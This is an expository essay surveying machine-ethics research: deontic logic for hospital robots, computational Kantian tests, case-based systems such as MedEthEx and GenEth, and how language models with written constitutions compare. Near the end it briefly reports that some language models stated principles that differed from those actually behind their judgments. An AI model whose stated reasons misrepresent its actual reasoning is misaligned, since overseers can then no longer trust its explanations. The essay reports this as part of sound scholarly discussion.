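Under J and J*, R1 meets its obligation by ending life support, which rules out the best outcome. O allows the best outcome, and fails to guarantee it only because it has no rule for R1.

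The logic is fine, but people supplied nearly all the ethics before the proof started. They wrote the codes and ranked the outcomes, and O* simply forbids the two acts ranked as bad. If the ranking were reversed, the same method would select J*.

The proof also needs the premise that robots do what they ought to do. Bringsjord and colleagues assumed this only for "stringent" obligations, where a robot ought to see to it that it ought to do something, and then treated the obligations in the codes as stringent. The assumption is reasonable for a program that acts only on the theorem prover's results, but for any other robot it leaves unproved whether the robot will meet its obligations, which is what a worried patient would want to know.

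### The surgeon who does not operate

Even if robots always meet their obligations, the people who work with them won't. Bringsjord and colleagues conceded that their method had no provision for what a robot should do after somebody has already done wrong. They illustrated the difficulty with a paradox that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. Let *s* mean that Jones performs lifesaving surgery, and *t* that he tells the patient he is going to. All of these statements could be true in a real hospital:

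1. Ought(*s*): Jones ought to perform the surgery.
2. Ought(*s* → *t*): it ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient.
3. not *s* → Ought(not *t*): if he doesn't perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. not *s*: he doesn't perform it.

Standard deontic logic, the usual starting point in textbooks, has two principles that cause trouble here. The first lets "ought" pass through an "if": from Ought(P → Q) it follows that if P ought to be, Q ought to be. Under the other, P and not-P cannot both be obligatory. A contradiction then takes four lines:

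5. Ought(*s*) → Ought(*t*), from line 2.
6. Ought(*t*), from lines 1 and 5.
7. Ought(not *t*), from lines 3 and 4.
8. not Ought(not *t*), from line 6, which contradicts line 7.

These four statements together lead to a contradiction, and in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction. A robot with them in its memory could prove that any action is permissible, including ending a patient's life support.

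Later logics avoid the problem by attaching each obligation to a context. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) uses a "dyadic" deontic logic, in which Ought(A | B) means that A is obligatory in context B. Jones's duties become Ought(*t* | *s*) and Ought(not *t* | not *s*), which don't conflict because he cannot both operate and not operate. A machine can then record that Jones did wrong and still work out what he should do next. Bringsjord's laboratory also moved in this direction, and *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* describes a system whose top layer includes conditional logic.

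Some conflicts are real, however, and a logic should not make them disappear. Wright argues in *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines* that when legal obligations conflict, the logic should expose the inconsistency so that the conflicting rights and duties can be explicitly qualified. This fits well with the 2006 plan to send hard cases to people.

Bringsjord and colleagues made two more concessions. The first was that a more expressive logic takes longer to search, though they expected no more than about four million formulas in total, which they thought existing software could handle fast enough. The second was that their hospital example was unusually simple. Even Asimov's law against harming people needs a richer logic than the one they used, because it covers every possible state of affairs that could injure somebody. In a logic that rich, a search may never end when there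 is no proof to find, so a robot would need a time limit.

Bringsjord and colleagues also conceded that their method is not fully general, since it cannot work unless people can write an ethical code for the robot. They strongly recommended that nobody use robots in life-or-death situations unless experts can state the governing principles in clear English.

### Three ways to compute Kant's test

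Bringsjord and colleagues left the choice of ethical code to people. Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, asked whether a machine could work out its own duties from Kant's categorical imperative by checking whether everyone could act on the same maxim. He thought that rules suited computers and that a machine would not suffer from weakness of will, because it would automatically do what it concluded it ought to do.

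Powers considered three views of how Kant's test works: mere consistency, commonsense practical reasoning, and coherence. He did not give the details of a formal system or a program, as Bentzen and Lindner (2018) point out in *A Formalization of Kant’s Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*. But the difficulties are easy to see if we try all three on Kant's example of the man who borrows money on a promise he doesn't intend to keep.

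To test the borrower's maxim for mere consistency, the machine turns it into a universal law, "everyone who needs money makes a false promise to repay it", and checks for a contradiction. A world where everyone did this would be unpleasant but logically possible, so the maxim passes. Powers had already warned in *Deontological Machine Ethics*, his paper for the 2005 symposium, that such a test might forbid only obviously contradictory maxims. He suggested adding "buttressing" rules. With the rule "if anyone makes false promises, nobody believes promises", the borrower's plan defeats itself. But this rule is false, since people make false promises every day and banks still lend money.

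**Commonsense reasoning.** A more realistic rule allows for exceptions, since people normally believe promises unless they have reason to doubt them. Logicians call this reasoning non-monotonic because new information can overturn a conclusion. One swindler changes little, but when everyone makes false promises, lenders have a reason for doubt and the maxim fails. That is the right answer, which makes this view the most promising of the three. But somebody has to decide how many false promises are too many and which exceptions count. For example, lenders might still trust their relatives, so a maxim of swindling only relatives would need a separate argument. The machine also has to check that no further exception applies, and no general procedure can do this for every set of rules.

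In the coherence approach, the machine keeps a consistent set of beliefs and maxims, and gives something up when a new one doesn't fit. This resembles belief revision, the study of how to change beliefs with as little disruption as possible. If the machine already accepts that people should keep their promises, it can reject the borrower's maxim because the two conflict. But it could also restore consistency by dropping the duty to keep promises. Its moral conclusion therefore depends on a ranking of which principles to give up last. A machine that started with principles permitting fraud could accept the maxim without any inconsistency.

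Later researchers made progress by changing what counts as a contradiction. Singh followed the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who asks whether the maxim would still achieve its purpose if everyone adopted it. This test also covers acts like killing, which remain possible however many people do them. Singh added Kant's test to the dyadic logic in about 100 lines of code and ran it in Isabelle, a program for constructing and checking proofs. On the assumption that nobody believes a statement that everyone lies about, the system proved that lying is forbidden but joking is permissible, because a joke can succeed without anyone believing it.

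Singh also found that the test leads to inconsistency unless it excludes empty maxims such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". Philosophers had not discussed this requirement, so programming the test made the theory clearer, as Moor had hoped. The test still has a more familiar problem, which Singh illustrates with a man called John Doe who decides to lie for money whenever his name is John Doe. His maxim passes because hardly anyone has that name, so somebody has to program the machine to treat names as morally irrelevant.

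Bentzen and Lindner programmed Kant's demand to treat people as ends, rather than relying on universal laws. In their system, anyone whom an action uses as a means must also benefit from one of its goals. The system forbids the false promise because the lender doesn't benefit. It also forbids Bob to give Alice flowers if his only goal is to cheer up Celia, who likes to see Alice happy. Bob may do it if Alice's happiness is also one of his goals. Bentzen and Lindner accept this result, but few people would want a robot to enforce it.

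### A Kantian logic from 2026

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, returned to the universal-law test with a logic that represents actions, causes, purposes and what an agent wills. A maxim has the form "I will do this action for this purpose". The machine supposes that the agent wills a world in which everyone with that purpose does the same, and that the agent acts on the maxim there too. It then looks for a contradiction:

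M is permissible if and only if: facts + Wills(agent, universal law of M) + Wills(agent, M) ⊬ contradiction

The symbol ⊬ means "does not prove". A maxim also counts as impermissible if the machine cannot prove it permissible, which is as cautious as the rule for the hospital robots. Olson tried the logic on three maxims of an imaginary agent called Karli.

| Karli's maxim | Background knowledge | Contradiction |
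|---|---|---|
| Make a false promise to get money for travel | Someone else wants travel money; a promise brings in money only if the lender believes it; lenders believe promises only if nobody makes false ones | Her promise does and does not get her the money |
| Murder a rival candidate to get a job and keep it | Someone else wants the job; murder secures it only if nobody murders the murderer | The murder does and does not secure the job |
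| Never help anyone, to have more leisure | Everyone wants leisure; everyone needs somebody's help to stay alive | She wills that she is alive and that she is not |

Karli must never make the false promise or commit the murder, but she only has to help some people at some time, which matches Kant's distinction between perfect and imperfect duties. Whether an act passes the test also depends on its purpose. Cutting someone with a knife to get her job fails, but cutting a willing patient in surgery to save her life passes, and nobody has to program surgery as an exception to a rule against harm.

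None of the background facts is a moral rule, so Olson can reasonably claim that the logic needs less built-in morality than most systems. But one of them, the same one as before, is false, because lenders do believe promises in a world where some people break them. Taken literally, Olson's premise means that a single swindler would stop all promises from working, and then an honest borrower's maxim would apparently fail too. Olson acknowledges the problem, citing Powers, and plans to add quantifiers such as "most" and "few".

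The logic also depends on somebody describing the action properly. If Karli's maxim is to "destroy a collection of cells", which is a true description of murder, it may pass. Olson admits that choosing the right description probably still requires moral judgment.

### Would building a Kantian machine break Kant's rules?

In "A Challenge for Machine Ethics" (2009), the philosopher Ryan Tonkens argued that Kant's ethics would forbid building the machine even if all these problems were solved. A moral agent in Kant's sense is rational and free. Engineers who build such an agent for human purposes, and design it so that it cannot choose wrongly, use it merely as a means and deny it the freedom that makes it a moral agent. In *Autonomous Reboot*, White calls this challenge "seemingly impossible" because the machine has to be both free and perfectly ethical.

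The best reply is that Powers's proposal doesn't require a free machine. He wrote in the 2011 reprint of his article that a "simulacrum of ethical deliberation" would be enough, and that many people may do no better. A program that checks maxims for consistency has no freedom to take away. Benossi and Bernecker, in *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics*, go further, arguing that people may deliberately prevent robots from becoming moral persons. This is close to Grau's advice to build robots without a self.

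Accepting this reply means accepting that such a machine is not a moral agent in Kant's sense. Manna and Nath (2021), in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, compare its behaviour to that of Kant's merchant, who charges a child the same as everyone else because honesty is good for business. He does what duty requires, but not because duty requires it. The distinction matters a great deal to a Kantian, though the child is treated fairly either way.

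### Moral rules in plain English

Bringsjord and colleagues used formal logic because, they wrote, machines could not work directly with ordinary language and would not be able to for the foreseeable future. For that reason, they argued, one "cannot simply feed" Asimov's laws to a robot and tell it to obey.

Today anyone can do this with a language model. A developer types the rules in English, and the model usually applies them sensibly to situations the developer never thought of. Companies also use written principles in training. In a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model uses such principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers, then learns from the improved versions. The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 mostly explains values and reasons. It relies more on the model's judgment than on strict rules, but it includes a short list of things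 Claude must never do.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, likewise combines firm rules with broad principles, and leaves the model to use its judgment when its instructions don't cover a situation. Bringsjord and colleagues wanted a robot to stop in such situations and call a human.

The 2006 premise was therefore wrong about the foreseeable future, and dropping the translation into logic has brought large gains. Nobody has to define "harm" in formulas or list every medical procedure. A model can usually recognise that "murder" is a better description than "destroying a collection of cells". Given the Jones case, it can advise him not to announce an operation he won't perform, without concluding that everything is permissible.

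Companies gave up the proof. A model's next action can't be deduced from the text of a constitution, so the evidence that a model follows its principles comes from testing, which Bringsjord and colleagues rejected as unreliable. In models from 2023 and 2024, the stated principle often differed from the one behind the judgments, and only more tests can show how far later models have improved. A language model also gives no dependable signal that a case lies outside the rules, and it can produce a confident answer where a theorem prover would find no proof and return nothing.

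This loss is easy to exaggerate, because the 2006 proof covered two acts in an imaginary hospital and assumed the robots would obey. The two methods can also work together. Singh's system still needs something to turn real situations into maxims, and a language model could do that, although a bad translation would make the proof worthless. A safer use of logic is to check a few dangerous actions. For example, a separate program could require proof that the right doctor has authorised ending a patient's life support before a model can do it. That takes a few formulas and a reliable record of who signed what, which is far less work than formalising medical ethics.

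## Can a machine learn right from wrong from cases?

Bringsjord and colleagues' method requires people to write an ethical code before a robot can use it to prove anything. But people often find it easier to say what someone should do in a particular case than to state a general rule. Three of the 2006 articles therefore start from cases. The Andersons and Armen wanted a machine to learn the general rule from them. McLaren's programs compare cases and leave the judgment to people. Guarini trained neural networks on cases, partly to find out whether moral judgment depends on rules at all.

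### A patient refuses treatment

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) described two programs. The earlier one, Jeremy, applied Bentham's moral arithmetic to rough estimates from the user, but the researchers gave up on utilitarianism because it can justify sacrificing an innocent person.

Their second program, MedEthEx, advises on one kind of dilemma. A doctor has recommended a treatment, and a competent adult patient has refused it. Should the doctor accept the refusal, or try again to change the patient's mind? Anderson and colleagues thought the answer depended on three prima facie duties, which they took from a well-known book on medical ethics by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. Somebody has to score both options on each duty:

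- Harm: +2 if the option will probably prevent severe harm, +1 if it will prevent some harm, 0 if it makes no difference, and −1 or −2 if it will probably lead to harm that the doctor could have prevented.
- Benefit: the same scale, for improvements in the patient's quality of life.
- Autonomy: −1 for trying again, +1 for accepting a decision that is not fully autonomous, and +2 for accepting one that is.

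A decision is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is free from outside pressure, and if pain, medication or irrational fear has not distorted the choice.

The program uses the differences between the two options' scores. On harm, trying again scores 0, 2 or 4 points more than accepting, depending on how much harm the treatment would prevent, and the same goes for benefit. On autonomy, trying again always scores less, by 2 points if the refusal is not fully autonomous and by 3 if it is. This makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases, and Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of them. Each number in the table is the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's.

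| Training case | Right answer | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs | Accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| 2. A patient has heard false rumours about a drug that would only relieve some symptoms of a virus | Accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 3. A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he is convinced he no longer has cancer | Try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
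| 4. A patient refuses simple surgery to remove a large growth from his face, apparently because he is depressed | Try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

The learning method was inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that cover every positive example and no negative one. Here a positive example is a pair of options in the right order, such as "accepting is better than trying again" for the religious patient. Swapping the two options gives a negative example. The search produces a set of clauses, each with a minimum for every duty, and keeps these minimums low as long as no negative example gets in. One option is better than the other if the differences satisfy at least one clause. MedEthEx learned four:

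| Clause | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | any | any | at least 3 |
| B | at least −1 | at least −3 | at least −1 |
| C | at least 1 | any | at least −2 |
| D | any | at least 3 | at least −2 |

In the cancer case, the differences in favour of trying again are 2 for harm, 2 for benefit and −2 for autonomy. The autonomy difference is too low for clauses A and B, and the benefit difference is too small for D. Clause C applies because it requires at least 1 for harm and at least −2 for autonomy, so the program recommends trying again. If we swap the options, the differences become −2, −2 and 2, and no clause applies.

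In a case that was not among the four, a patient might refuse an antibiotic because a friend has told him it is poison, even though it would save his life and restore his health. The differences would be 4, 4 and −2, so clauses C and D would both apply and the doctor should try again. If the same patient refused for religious reasons, the differences would be 4, 4 and −3. No clause would then support trying again, and under clause A the doctor should accept the refusal.

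The doctor should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and the treatment would either prevent any harm or greatly improve the patient's life. Anderson and Anderson wrote in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009) that ethicists' judgments already implied this principle, but they believed nobody had explicitly stated it before.

A simpler program would give each duty a fixed weight and add up the scores, but Anderson and colleagues said this could not express how the duties relate. For these scores, they were right. Let *h*, *b* and *a* be positive weights for harm, benefit and autonomy:

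- Case 3 requires 2*h* + 2*b* > 2*a*, so *h* + *b* must be more than *a*.
- Case 1 requires 3*a* > 4*h* + 4*b*, so *h* + *b* must be less than three quarters of *a*.

No weights can do both, but the problem comes from the scale. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 8 instead of 2, weights of 1.2 for harm, 0.6 for benefit and 1 for autonomy would give the right answer in all 18 cases.

### How much did MedEthEx learn?

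The program had a lot of help in getting 18 answers from four examples. Anderson and colleagues chose the training cases, and the program derived each clause from one of them. The right answers came from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist, whose views, they wrote, reflected a general consensus.

Twelve of the other 14 answers also follow from the training cases by common sense. For example, if the doctor should try again when a treatment would prevent some harm and bring some benefit, the doctor should also try again when it would prevent severe harm and bring great benefit. In the remaining two cases, the patient's refusal is not fully autonomous, and the treatment would prevent some harm or severe harm but not improve the patient's quality of life. Only these two required the program to generalise, and two cases are very little evidence that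 a machine can learn ethics. The program got both right because its search favoured clauses that restrict as few duties as possible.

People have to do the hardest moral work before the program starts. For example, someone has to decide whether a man who refuses surgery is depressed or has accepted his appearance, and the recommendation depends entirely on that decision. Anderson and colleagues planned an interface that would ask the user questions and turn the answers into scores, but ethicists would have to supply the knowledge behind the questions.

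They defended their method by appealing to John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which people move back and forth between judgments about cases and general principles. A principle that gives the wrong answer in a new case has to change, so it doesn't matter much that the first version came from only four cases. This is a reasonable defence of learning from a few examples. But in reflective equilibrium, people can also change their minds about a case because it conflicts with a principle they find convincing. In MedEthEx only the principle changes, because the ethicists' answers are the data.

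### From the hospital to the road

The Andersons used the same principle in EthEl, a system that decides when to remind a patient about medication and when a refusal is serious enough to report to a supervisor. Reporting a refusal is EthEl's equivalent of trying again. They later put such a principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot, so that the robot itself acted on it.

In MedEthEx, people had fixed the duties and the scales in advance. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) removed this limitation with a program that builds both through dialogue with an ethicist. If two cases have identical scores but the ethicist gives them different answers, either the description lacks some morally relevant feature or the scale is too coarse. The program detects the contradiction, and the ethicist has to explain the difference. This is a useful way to make an expert's reasons explicit, and probably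 a better idea than anything in MedEthEx.

One example was a car that can take control from its driver. It should not take over from a driver who is speeding to hospital with a passenger, but it should if the driver has not started to brake for a person in the road. GenEth learned a rule with five clauses from six cases. Under one clause, an action is better if it does more to keep the car in its lane. Under another, it is better if it does more to prevent imminent harm to people. Suppose a driver swerves to avoid a child, and automatic control would keep the car in its lane and hit the child. Taking control is then better under the first clause and worse under the second. A rule can therefore agree with every case in its training and still be useless in an obvious new one. Anderson and Anderson acknowledged that so few cases could not cover everything and expected more cases to refine the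 rule.

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth with 28 questions about medication reminders, treatment refusals, search and rescue, and driving. Five ethicists answered them, and 123 of the 140 answers (88%) agreed with the program. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without her, agreement was still high at 95 of 112 (85%), but 60% of the questions came from the training cases. The ethicists disagreed with the program most often about patients who refuse treatment, the dilemma used in the 2006 article partly because medical ethicists tend to agree about it. The Andersons now thought an autonomous system was less likely to work in such a sensitive area.

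Other researchers have used parts of the approach. In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, Meier, Hein and colleagues built an advisory program on the same three medical duties and trained it on clinical cases, but with a different learning method. The Andersons have also looked beyond ethicists for their data. With Awad and colleagues, they propose asking the public about short stories in which values conflict and using machine learning to extract principles from the answers.

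### Comparing cases without a verdict

In *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning*, McLaren (2006) described his two programs as partial models of casuistry, the branch of ethics that compares new problems with earlier cases. The corresponding technique in AI is case-based reasoning. Neither program produces a rule or a decision.

Truth-Teller compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. McLaren and Ashley (1995), in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, give the example of Victor, a young lawyer who has never handled the kind of transaction his client needs, and Terry, a children's baseball coach who discovers that his star player is three months too old for the league. Should they say so? The program compares their situations in four steps:

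1. It matches the reasons in the two cases. Victor's client has a right to know about his inexperience, and the other teams have a right to a game played by the rules, so both men have a reason of fairness to tell the truth.
2. It judges how strong each reason is. Fairness counts for more in Victor's case because a client places special trust in a lawyer.
3. It selects the similarities and differences that matter for this comparison. Terry has an additional reason, to set an example of honesty for children, and unlike Victor he has no selfish reason for telling the truth.
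4. It writes the comparison in English, with arguments that each man has the stronger reason to be honest.

The program does more than count shared features. McLaren and Ashley paired Victor's dilemma with Josh's, in which a murderer asks Josh where his next victim lives. The program put the threat to the victim's life first and reported that the two dilemmas were difficult to compare.

Five professional ethicists graded 20 of the program's comparisons and two written by people, one by a graduate student in medical ethics and one by a law professor. The ethicists did not know which were which. On a scale from 1 to 10, the program's average scores were 6.3 for reasonableness, 6.2 for completeness and 6.1 for sensitivity to context, against 8.2, 7.7 and 7.8 for the human comparisons. Two of the program's comparisons scored higher than one of the human ones on all three measures. In a second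 test, where the program compared Victor's case with five others, it scored 6.7, 6.9 and 7.0.

These are good results for 1995, but they measure only how well the program compared cases. McLaren and Ashley had already written each case in a formal notation that listed the people, their relationships, the possible actions and the reasons for each action. Two human texts are also too few for a proper comparison, and they were not about the same pairs of cases, as McLaren and Ashley pointed out. Several of the ethicists complained that the program's comparisons included no "what if?" questions.

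SIROCCO retrieves earlier engineering ethics cases and provisions of a professional code that may be relevant to a new case. In *Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO*, McLaren and Ashley (1999) wanted to find out how people connect abstract principles to specific facts. For example, an engineer inspecting a building for its owner might find a dangerous defect and be told to keep it confidential. One provision requires engineers to protect the public and another requires them to keep clients' secrets, but neither covers what to do when the two conflict. An ethics board's earlier decisions can help because they connect such provisions to particular facts. McLaren compared SIROCCO's suggestions with the cases and provisions the board had cited, and the program did better than an ordinary text search.

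He had several reasons for leaving the decision to people. *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011), the reprint of his article, explains that ethical principles are too abstract for formal deduction, that no theory has universal agreement, and that programming any theory requires simplifying assumptions and subjective interpretation. People's moral premises are also varied, poorly understood and often tied to religion. A program that retrieves the wrong case wastes a little of an engineer's time, whereas one that makes the wrong decision could get someone killed. Leaving the decision to people is a safeguard only if they read the cases, and someone in a hurry may treat the first case listed as the answer.

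### Jack, Jill and moral particularism

Guarini trained a neural network to classify short descriptions of killing and letting die as permissible or impermissible. In *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, Wallach (2007) reports that an early version was trained on 22 cases. Jack killing Jill counted as permissible in a case where innocent lives were saved, but not in one where he made a lot of money. The network was "relatively good" at classifying another 38 cases. But it was sensitive to its training set and could develop a bias against men or women if Jack and Jill did not appear in exactly matching cases.

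A later version received each case one phrase at a time, for example "Jill", "kills", "Jack" and then a motive or consequence. Its 24 hidden units processed each phrase together with a copy of their previous state, which served as a working memory. Guarini explains that the network learned much faster if he trained it to classify the incomplete case at every step instead of only at the end. He trained this version on 59 cases and tested it on 267.

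The experiment mattered to philosophers because of the debate about moral particularism. Particularists such as Jonathan Dancy hold that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case can count against it in another. Pleasure is usually good, but a torturer's pleasure makes the torture worse. Dancy had suggested that neural networks might show how people learn right from wrong without principles. A network that sorts cases correctly without any stated moral rule seems to support him.

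Guarini distinguished two ways to understand a principle such as "killing is wrong". If it is a total standard, it has no exceptions, so Jill does wrong if she kills Jack in self-defence. If it is a contributory standard, killing always counts against an act, but self-defence can outweigh it. This second reading is close to Ross's idea of a prima facie duty. Guarini argued that contributory standards describe the network's behaviour well, even though nobody programmed them in and a feature's weight can vary from case to case. He therefore favoured a position between Dancy's particularism and an ethics of strict rules.

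His other argument concerned changing one's mind. In an example by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, someone kidnaps you and connects your kidneys to a violinist who will die without you. Thomson thought you may disconnect yourself, and that abortion after rape is similar enough to be permissible too. Guarini trained the network to accept letting someone die to escape such a burden, but to reject killing to escape it. After training, the network classified one of the killing cases as impermissible, even though in one way it could count as more similar to the permissible cases.

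A person who noticed this might reconsider one of the two judgments by asking whether the difference between killing and letting die matters here, and her answer would be something like a principle. The network could not do this. According to Wallach, it could not work out a principle or explain its classifications, and Guarini thought that more fully developed moral agents would need to. He could have retrained it with a different answer, but then he would have been the one reconsidering the case. In *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (2013), Guarini still held that the network cannot offer reasons by itself, though another system might use the network's sense of similarity to reason about cases.

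The network is weak evidence for or against particularism. Guarini gave it only six motives and eight consequences, nearly all of which people already consider morally important, so it did not have to identify what matters in a situation. This would be a serious gap in a design for a robot, but Guarini says in *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* (2011), his chapter in the Andersons' book, that he wanted to understand human moral reasoning.

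### What language models change

A language model also learns from cases, though nobody selects them one by one. Its training text includes novels, court rulings, advice columns and arguments between strangers, many of which contain moral judgments. Developers then train it on examples of good answers. If a user describes the man who thinks the antibiotic is poison, the model can recognise the danger to his life and the false belief behind his refusal without anybody scoring the case on three duties. It can also reconsider a judgment when someone points out a similar case, which Guarini's network could not do.

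On the other hand, nobody can trace the model's answer to particular cases. With GenEth, an engineer can look up which clause produced a recommendation and which training case produced the clause. This makes mistakes like the one about staying in lane easy to find and correct.

Researchers have tested language models' moral reasoning many times, but mostly on tasks that, like MedEthEx's, don't require the machine to find the morally relevant features of a case. *Beyond Verdicts*, a review by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar for the 2026 AAAI conference, examined 69 papers published from 2020 to 2025. Almost all of them gave the models short scenarios in which someone had already picked out those features. The reviewers compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and then testing it on the last 1%. They found only one paper that gave models a raw stream of information and left them to find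 what mattered.

The papers also concentrate on verdicts. All but one asked for moral judgments, and 52 compared the answers with a reference standard, such as the views of experts or paid online workers. Snoswell and colleagues think this is a mistake, because reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral problems. They would rather check whether a model's verdicts fall within a reasonable range, whether it treats similar cases alike and whether it has good reasons. Although 33 papers asked models for reasons, none investigated whether those reasons had led to the verdict.

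The Andersons could reply that they avoided this problem by working only where ethicists agree. That is a fair reply for a program with 18 cases, but people also ask language models questions on which ethicists disagree.

The review's searches ended in July 2025, and the newest models may be much better at picking out what matters, but short scenarios cannot show this. A better test would give a model several days of hospital ward notes, in which one line among the blood pressure readings mentions a rumour the patient has heard, and check whether the model connects the rumour with his refusal. A good doctor would also ask him why he was refusing. Only three of the 69 papers tested whether a model can identify when it needs more information before judging.
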